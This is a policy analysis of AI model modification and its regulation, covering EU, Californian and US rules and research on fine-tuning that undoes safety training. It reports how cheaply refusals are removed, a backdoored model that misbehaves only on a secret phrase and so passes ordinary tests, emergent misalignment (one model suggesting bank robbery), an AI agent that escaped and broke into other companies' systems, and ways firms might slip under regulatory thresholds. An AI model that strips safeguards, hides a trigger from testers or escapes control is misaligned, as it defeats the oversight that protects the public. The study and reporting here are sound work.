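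Even a narrow, well-planned update to one system can make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different from those used to validate the alarm system, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and the rules don't make clear who should check how the two work together.

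### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, usually have no assessed purpose against which to judge a change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use computing power as an indicator of whether a change is significant. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

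The threshold does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's life cycle. It says this is because developers constantly compress models, merge their weights and train one model on another's outputs, so there is no clear line between one model and the next. Under an earlier draft, a developer's own changes could have created a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts.

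Under these rules, a developer's duties continue throughout a model's life cycle. It must keep its documentation current, and if the model presents systemic risk, it must also keep assessing and reducing that risk, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. These systemic-risk duties come closer to continuing authorisation than to a threshold for review. For models below the systemic-risk level, the continuing duties concern documentation and copyright, so a developer could weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it and owe the Commission's AI Office little more than updated documentation.

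Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through its provider's service are a borderline case. The European Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, and the provider often has that control.

### A worked example of the threshold

A common estimate for the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and roughly four more to calculate how to adjust the weight.

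For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- One-third threshold: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning on a million tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tuning run uses one five-millionth of the computation set by the threshold. The modifier would have to train the whole model on another five trillion tokens, a third of the original amount, to reach it. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the size of the model cancels out of this comparison. A fixed threshold would have covered people who retrained large models on modest amounts of data, but not those who retrained small models on a great deal.

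If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set a substitute threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The example model falls below 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its substitute threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² unless the Commission had designated it as a systemic-risk model. That is 1/63 of the true threshold, but still about 79,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning run.

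The relative rule allows the most additional training for the largest models. If a developer used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, another company could add 3 × 10²⁵ and stay under the threshold. That is three times the amount at which the Act presumes a new model to be among the most capable.

### What computing power misses

Removing safeguards takes very little computation, as does knowledge editing. The model already has the dangerous knowledge, so the modifier only has to change whether the model will use it. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the computation threshold in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide by compliance practitioners. They add that downstream companies will often find it hard to estimate the computation.

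The European Commission concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy and expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. It defends the rule as forward-looking because companies may spend more on modifications in future. It also prefers a number that companies can calculate to a rule that would require thousands of small firms to judge capabilities. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden.

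The duties placed on providers strengthen this defence, because a lower threshold would produce a lot of paperwork about small datasets and do very little for safety. If fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens made someone its provider, that person would have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. None of these duties would require testing whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

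The defence is weaker for models with systemic risk, because a modifier who became the provider would have to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should be responsible for it. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including a cheap training run that removes safeguards. This division of work is sensible before release, but foresight doesn't help with copies that people have already downloaded.

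The guidelines may leave regulators some room to act. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the model's systemic risk has changed significantly. An official could argue that a small training run that removed a powerful model's safeguards meets that test. The Commission has made that argument harder in its published answers, where it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

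A better trigger would depend on both the amount of training and its effects. A modifier could run a standard set of safety tests after any change to the weights and face a full review if the results fell below a set level. The tests would cost far less than a new assessment, but they would have to be good enough that a model would not pass if its safeguards failed on questions outside the test.

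### California's trigger

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

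The law doesn't define "substantially modified," but it requires larger developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The drafters avoided setting a number that would soon go out of date, but they let each large developer choose its own threshold, and smaller developers don't have to publish one.

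California's trigger can cover retraining that doesn't visibly change the service, while the federal FRONTIER Act might not. Neither requires approval before the modified model goes into use.

| Rule | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A new conformity assessment |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | A significant change by another company, indicated by more than a third of the original computation | The modifier takes on a provider's duties |
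| FDA change control plans | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A new submission before release |
| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified" frontier model, as the developer interprets the term | A public report |

Under all four rules, the company that makes a change is also the first to judge whether it counts.

### Staying just under the line

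A company has good reasons to conclude that its change isn't significant. Breaking the EU's rules for high-risk systems or general-purpose models can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, so few large companies will ignore them openly. It is cheaper to redesign the change so that it falls below the threshold. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision," a blend of avoidance and evasion, because it follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

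Yew and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company might alter a high-risk system through written instructions instead of fine-tuning. The behaviour could change just as much, but the company could more easily argue that it had not substantially modified the system. Developers could also spread training across many devices, making the total computation hard to measure. These are predictions, because when they wrote in 2025 the Act was too new for much evidence of how companies would respond.

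Whether companies alter a model or only what surrounds it already affects how they classify themselves. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks and insurers. It adds instructions and document searches to other companies' models without changing the models, and its terms exclude high-risk uses. On that basis, and with an outside legal opinion, it regards itself as a distributor, which has lighter duties than a provider. A competitor that fine-tuned a model to get the same behaviour would have more legal questions to answer, though nothing suggests that Unique AI chose its methods to avoid regulation.

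Companies can also stay under the one-third threshold by splitting up a change. For example, one company could retrain a model with 30% of the original computation and pass it to another that does the same. Providers of high-risk systems can also exploit the exemption for planned changes. They can describe future updates broadly, so that their own changes never trigger a review, and describe the intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer who goes beyond it becomes responsible. Notified bodies can resist vague plans when they carry out the assessment, but many providers will assess themselves.

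The exemption for older systems may do more damage than any of these. A provider whose recruitment system went on sale before December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules by leaving its design unchanged. Some providers will therefore put off improvements, and the systems that change least will be ones nobody has assessed under the Act.

Regulators can limit gradual drift by requiring providers to compare each update with the version the regulator approved. Suppose a provider may release an update without review if accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point, and each of ten updates lowers accuracy by half a point. If the provider compares each version with the one before, all ten pass and the system ends up five points less accurate. If it compares each version with the approved one, the third update fails. Under a related rule in US medical device law, a manufacturer that seeks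 clearance because its device resembles an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, not one later changed under a plan. An AI regulator could adopt the same baseline, but it would have to make providers keep the approved version in working order, since a new test often requires running the old system again.

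## The case for regulating developers and uses instead of models

Continuing authorisation and review thresholds both require someone to identify the model a regulator approved and decide when it has become a different one. Supporters of the third position would avoid this problem by regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI, or the ways people use it.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

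In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as organisations. The paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, includes a sample statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

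Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so US law mostly regulates banks as institutions. A hosted chatbot is more like the bank's product, because its provider keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards. They conclude that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se."

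Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's security. A company might own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. Each could pass its own safety test, and the danger would come from using them together.

A threshold based on revenue alone can miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. Under the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, which used only revenue thresholds, such a laboratory could have trained frontier models without any duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, the sponsors closed this gap by adding development spending to the thresholds and giving basic duties to every company above the computing threshold.

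### Why triggers based on a model age badly

Computing power was once a reasonable guide to which models needed attention. For several years, developers improved models mainly by making the initial training run bigger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict the next model's abilities by tracking chips and electricity use.

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same month, OpenAI introduced its o1 models, which perform better when they have more computing time for each answer. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

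A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computation that produced artificial training data. They also ask what to do about a model that keeps learning after release, which would have no finished version for a regulator to approve.

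Maldonado would still regulate models but define them by what they can do, and would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation update the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that experts don't yet agree on how to measure dangerous abilities. They also warn that regulating developers once they find a dangerous ability would give them a reason not to look for one.

Under the proposed alternative, each covered company would report regularly on whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add to the risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

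This would cover a provider that quietly retrains a hosted model, a case the FRONTIER Act's definition of substantial modification may miss. The company would still judge which decisions count as major, as it now judges which modifications count as substantial. But a wrong judgement would do less damage, because the change should still appear in the next scheduled report.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. At a minimum, companies would disclose how they train and test their models. They might also have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent safety auditors. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection. Entity-based regulation could therefore include a licence that a company can lose.

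Most current frontier laws combine the two approaches. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among US states and internationally that developers should be required to publish safety frameworks. California's law applies to companies that train a large enough model, but the framework it requires covers the company's practices as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

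### Safety depends on how people use a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, reject model-level approval for a different reason. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that most questions about a model's safety can't be answered without knowing where and how people will use it.

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the recipient to a malicious web page. The email may say only that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click a link. The model that writes it has no access to the web page, so it cannot distinguish the request from ordinary marketing. A developer would therefore have to block the model from writing any emails to prevent it from writing phishing emails.

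They make a similar point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, which a propagandist could then present misleadingly. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

On this view, an intact model can be unsafe. According to McDermid, Jia and Habli's *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), safety engineers have long assumed this. They assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. A car cleared for dry motorways may be dangerous on an icy lane, even if nobody has changed its software.

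An altered model can also be safe. Suppose a security company retrains an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses to write attack code. If only vetted staff can use it, and only to test the networks of clients who have agreed, removing the safeguard may do no harm. A rule based only on the model would allow the car and ban the security company's tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so training a model to refuse requests for them makes sense. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to deliberate misuse. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe agrees that many safeguards belong outside the model but objects to ruling out safeguards within it.

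AI agents weaken the argument further. A model that writes one email lacks context, but an agent that researches the victim, builds the fake page and collects the passwords has most of that context. The OpenAI agent that escaped in July 2026 broke into other companies' systems without anyone misusing its output. The essay shows that unaltered weights are poor evidence of safety, but regulators still have good reason to ask what a model does when it acts by itself.

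### The value of being able to modify a model

Developers release weights largely so that other people can change them. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face are among the signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open-weight models. The signatories say that adapting these models lets organisations meet their own needs and avoid depending on a single supplier, and they oppose "premature restrictions." A duty to keep a model unmodified would prohibit this adaptation. The hospital that trained a model on its own abbreviations would lose its permission, even though it used the model as its developer intended.

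The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) adds that modification can improve safety. It warns that users without the materials to make meaningful changes may be unable to secure a system or audit it fully. If an open-weight model's original developer has lost interest in it, users may also have to make repairs themselves.

California's AI Transparency Act already ties a licence to one safeguard. It requires large providers of generative AI to mark their output as AI-made. If a licensee alters the system so that it can no longer add the mark, the provider must revoke the licence. A court can order a licensee who keeps using the system after that to stop, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

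GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected to the revocation duty when legislators proposed to amend the Act in 2026. Open-source licences are normally perpetual and irrevocable, so that people who build on shared work know they can keep using it. The companies said revocation was unnecessary because the law already applies directly to developers who modify and deploy a system. They proposed that the original developer explain good practice in its documentation instead.

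The point about direct enforcement is good, since the original developer will often not know who has altered its model. The objection that licenses are irrevocable is weaker, because irrevocability is a licensing convention that a legislature can override. The companies' proposal would also leave the state to find everyone who alters a model.

The argument from open modification succeeds against any rule that requires the files to stay the same, but it is much weaker against a rule that allows any change as long as the result still passes specified safety tests. The main objection to that kind of rule would be cost. The Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla figures showing that open models account for 20% of AI use by volume but only 4% of revenue, so many of their developers could struggle to pay for repeated testing.

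Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the letter a few days after it appeared. He opposes banning open-weight models and agrees that they widen access and give customers more control. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He therefore wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

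Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell chips or cloud computing to people who run open ones. But Microsoft and its co-signatories concede the most important fact here, that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse."

### The small company with a powerful model

A company with twelve employees could download a powerful open-weight model, spend $50,000 removing its safeguards and sell access to the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would not cover the company, because its spending would be far below their $1 billion threshold.

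Ball's (2025) full draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, has the same gap. Anyone who fine-tunes a model counts as the developer of the new version, but only companies that have spent at least $1 billion over 36 months must publish a safety framework. The twelve-person company would therefore be a developer without that duty.

The FRONTIER Act's basic duties might cover the company, because the U.S. House of Representatives text counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the model's threshold. But the text defines a frontier developer as a company that trained a model above that threshold, and a company that added only a short final run could argue that it did not train the model.

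Ball and Ramakrishnan have a convincing answer to deliberate evasion. A large developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. This doesn't close the gap, because the twelve-person company is small and isn't hiding anything, and someone else paid for the expensive part of its product.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. If that holds, an ability that worries regulators when a large developer first achieves it could appear within a year in a model that anyone can modify.

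Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models that are behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms developed these models, a second entity-based rule might work. Otherwise, governments might consider restricting who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

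As a partial solution, Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover the twelve-person company, however much it had spent, but not a criminal who ran the weights privately. Licensing each model would have the same weakness after release.

### When rules about use come too late

Laws on fraud, discrimination and hacking apply whatever tool the offender used. They work best when each offence does limited harm, because punishing one offender can deter the next. They are poorly suited to Amodei's example of an engineered virus, where a single offence could kill a great many people.

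Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences outside the model can work before anyone is harmed. An email scanner blocks a phishing message before the recipient clicks. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and spread it, and governments can put controls on those steps. This is a good answer as long as the steps remain difficult. Their essay already acknowledged in 2024 that AI could help somewhat with them, and that such defences place a large burden on the rest of society.

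Ball and Ramakrishnan are also sceptical of relying on rules about use, because users usually cannot tell if training has made a model deceptive. Use rules can also be far too broad. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on access to jobs. They argue that a business could plausibly have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

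### Monitoring and patching without a licence for each model

Entity-based rules can require much of the maintenance that supporters of continuing authorisation want. Ball's draft would require large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they respond to safety incidents, secure their updates and decide when a modified model needs new tests. They would also have to include criteria for stopping deployment and state whether and how they can promptly shut down the copies they host. The Federal Trade Commission could seek penalties and court orders for violations.

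The draft mainly requires companies to describe what they do, so a developer could comply by stating truthfully that it has no quick way to shut a model down. A stricter law could require every covered company to test the safeguards on all its hosted models each month and fix serious failures by a deadline. This duty would apply to whatever models the company was running, so nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a new model.

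The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would go further in one respect. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Representative Ted Lieu's office. TechTarget reports that a $500 million revenue threshold would probably limit the bill to major developers. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to his office.

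A shutdown order has to identify what the company must shut down. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want any legal consequence to depend on where one model ends and another begins. That is possible for reports and repairs, but much harder for a suspension, which also has to cover altered versions of the model, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do. An official could instead suspend everything the company runs, but would rarely dare to cut off hundreds of millions of users because of one broken filter.

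## How easily fine-tuning undoes safety, and whether it can be prevented

Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text, then teach it which requests to decline in a short second stage. Fine-tuning can undo that second stage. If this is easy to do, permission to operate cannot sensibly depend on the model's refusals once other people can train it.

### Removing refusals with ten examples

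*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early measurement of how fine-tuning affects safety. The researchers tested two models that were current at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through the company's paid service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had open weights. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst score.

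| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless general-purpose dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

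The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2 it took five steps, each an adjustment of the weights after processing a batch of examples. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst score, so stricter screening would have caught them, but GPT-4 also passed the ten examples with no openly harmful content.

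The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter most for ordinary customers. Neither dataset is meant to weaken safety, but fine-tuning on either one made the models several times more likely to comply with harmful requests. A company that fine-tuned a model to follow office instructions could weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it, unless it tested them afterwards.

Qi and colleagues also tried adding examples of proper refusals to the fine-tuning data. When they mixed 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23% instead of 91.8%. Adding refusals to the Alpaca dataset reduced the rate from 31.8% to about 20%. In both cases, the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

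A safety test after fine-tuning can miss deliberate tampering. Researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave mainly when a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when they added the phrase. A regulator who relied on the ordinary test would probably have approved the model.

### Evidence from newer models

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the best closed models, because providers decide which models customers may fine-tune. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 because it was the largest frontier model available through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The newest closed models may resist such fine-tuning better, but there is little public evidence to show whether they do.

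The evidence is much stronger for open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even the most advanced safety training within dozens of steps. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the amount of training or data required.

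*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the "safety gap". It cites *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) as evidence that this gap widens with model size. Even if a larger model refuses as reliably as a smaller one, it can do more harm when someone removes the refusals.

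### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also make a model malicious in areas that the training data never mentioned. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when they trained the same model on secure code, so the flawed answers caused it rather than training on code in general.

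*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model would misbehave on questions that weren't picked for their results.

An OpenAI team repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers and, as a control, other copies on correct answers to the same questions. Incorrect advice in every field caused broad misalignment, while correct advice caused none. After training on bad car advice, one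 copy answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to spot.

Wang and colleagues got the same result with a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. They also got it by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers instead of showing it examples. Data written by people was less harmful than their synthetic data, causing broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

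One study found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A provider that notices the problem can therefore repair a hosted model quickly, but someone who wants the misalignment can leave it in place or train it back in.

Later studies found high rates of misaligned answers in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from zero to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts outside their training areas, with eight answers to each. The rates were 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

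### How reliable the effect is

Careless fine-tuning does not always produce a malicious model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of either insecure or secure code. They measured the effect of insecure code as the difference between the two versions of each model, because even training on secure code can weaken safety somewhat. Two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points lower after training on insecure code than on secure code in one run, and 4.4 points lower in the other. For Qwen3-235B, the gaps were 1.0 and 1.2 points.

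Both of these models have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more susceptible overall. But size alone does not explain the result, since Llama-3.3-70B is much smaller and became badly misaligned after training on financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after fine-tuning on medical data. A developer who tested a model with one dataset would learn little about how it would respond to another.

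The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill after eight of 40 training steps, before its alignment had measurably fallen. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Early stopping can therefore help a customer who wants a safe model, but it will not stop an attacker.

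Other researchers doubt that the measurements are sound. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training did induce misalignment, but that the results changed with minor properties of the data. Adding a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a model almost at once, but much of the effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets, and finds that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may misbehave in entirely different ways.

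Prevention has had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI, including one mixture with extra material about well-aligned AI. All four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three mitigations used in production. The mitigations reduced misalignment, but some of it reappeared in particular contexts, including after some harmless prompts.

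Screening the training data is not a complete answer either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Emergent misalignment does occur, but irregularly, and a provider cannot reliably predict it from the subject of the training data or the size of the model. The provider therefore has to test the finished model on questions far outside the subject of the update.

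### Compression

Many people who download a large model shrink it before they run it. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning deletes weights that contribute little. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at four bits, which can be small enough to run on a good workstation. They usually do this to save memory and have no interest in the safeguards.

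Casper and colleagues cite studies in which pruning and quantisation impaired safety. There is less evidence of this than of harm from fine-tuning, and their review gives no rates. They also note that researchers have not yet attacked tamper-resistant models with either method, so a model that withstands fine-tuning could still lose its safeguards when someone compresses it. A developer's tests of the full-size model are therefore weak evidence about the safety of the compressed versions people run at home.

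### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training looks for weights that behave well as they stand. Tamirisa and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), looked for weights that would still behave well after an attack. In simplified form, their method chooses the weights θ that minimise

λ × average of *S*(*a*(θ)) over many attacks *a* + μ × *U*(θ)

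Here *a*(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and *S* is high if the attack has recovered a dangerous ability. *U* is high if the unattacked model does badly at ordinary tasks. The numbers λ and μ set how much each goal counts. During training, the computer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, measures what the attack recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack will recover less.

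Casper and colleagues point out that these defences train against a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can choose another. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, a figure that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats. One step can use dozens of examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Defences that lasted longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

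How long a defence lasts also depends on who tests it and how. Casper and colleagues cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and others, 2024) for the finding that results are sensitive to the attacker's training settings, and that a defence that looks strong against one attack can fail against another. A developer's own durability score is therefore almost useless to a regulator unless independent testers have tried to break the defence with attacks of their choice.

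### Leaving dangerous material out

A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training began. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. An attacker has to teach the model the missing subject from scratch, which takes far more training than reviving knowledge it already has.

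Thousands of fine-tuning steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That is perhaps a hundred times what Qi and colleagues paid, but almost anyone could afford it. Suitable training data may be harder to obtain than computing power, and researchers don't yet know how much of an obstacle that is. An attacker can also skip the training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant textbook or paper.

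Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of technical knowledge. It does much less for narrower scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Its effectiveness also depends on how the developer filters, since a version applied to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective.

Hacking is a particularly hard case because defenders need most of the skills that attackers use. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%. That is still more than twice its predecessor's 33%. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*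 (December 2026), so anyone with suitable data can now try to train the missing material back in.

### Controls inside the weights and around them

The experiments so far concern safeguards a model learned in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September study of twenty ways to govern AI models while they run, separates these safeguards from controls in the surrounding software and at the provider.

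| Where the control sits | Examples | Does it survive a change to the weights? | What happens on a private copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Learned refusals | No, further training can remove it | The owner can train it away |
| In the serving software | Limits on which tools a model may use; a sealed environment for running code | Yes, unless the attacker also controls the software | The owner can switch it off |
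| At the provider | A separate filter, usage limits, account suspension | Yes, unless the attacker also controls the platform | It is absent |

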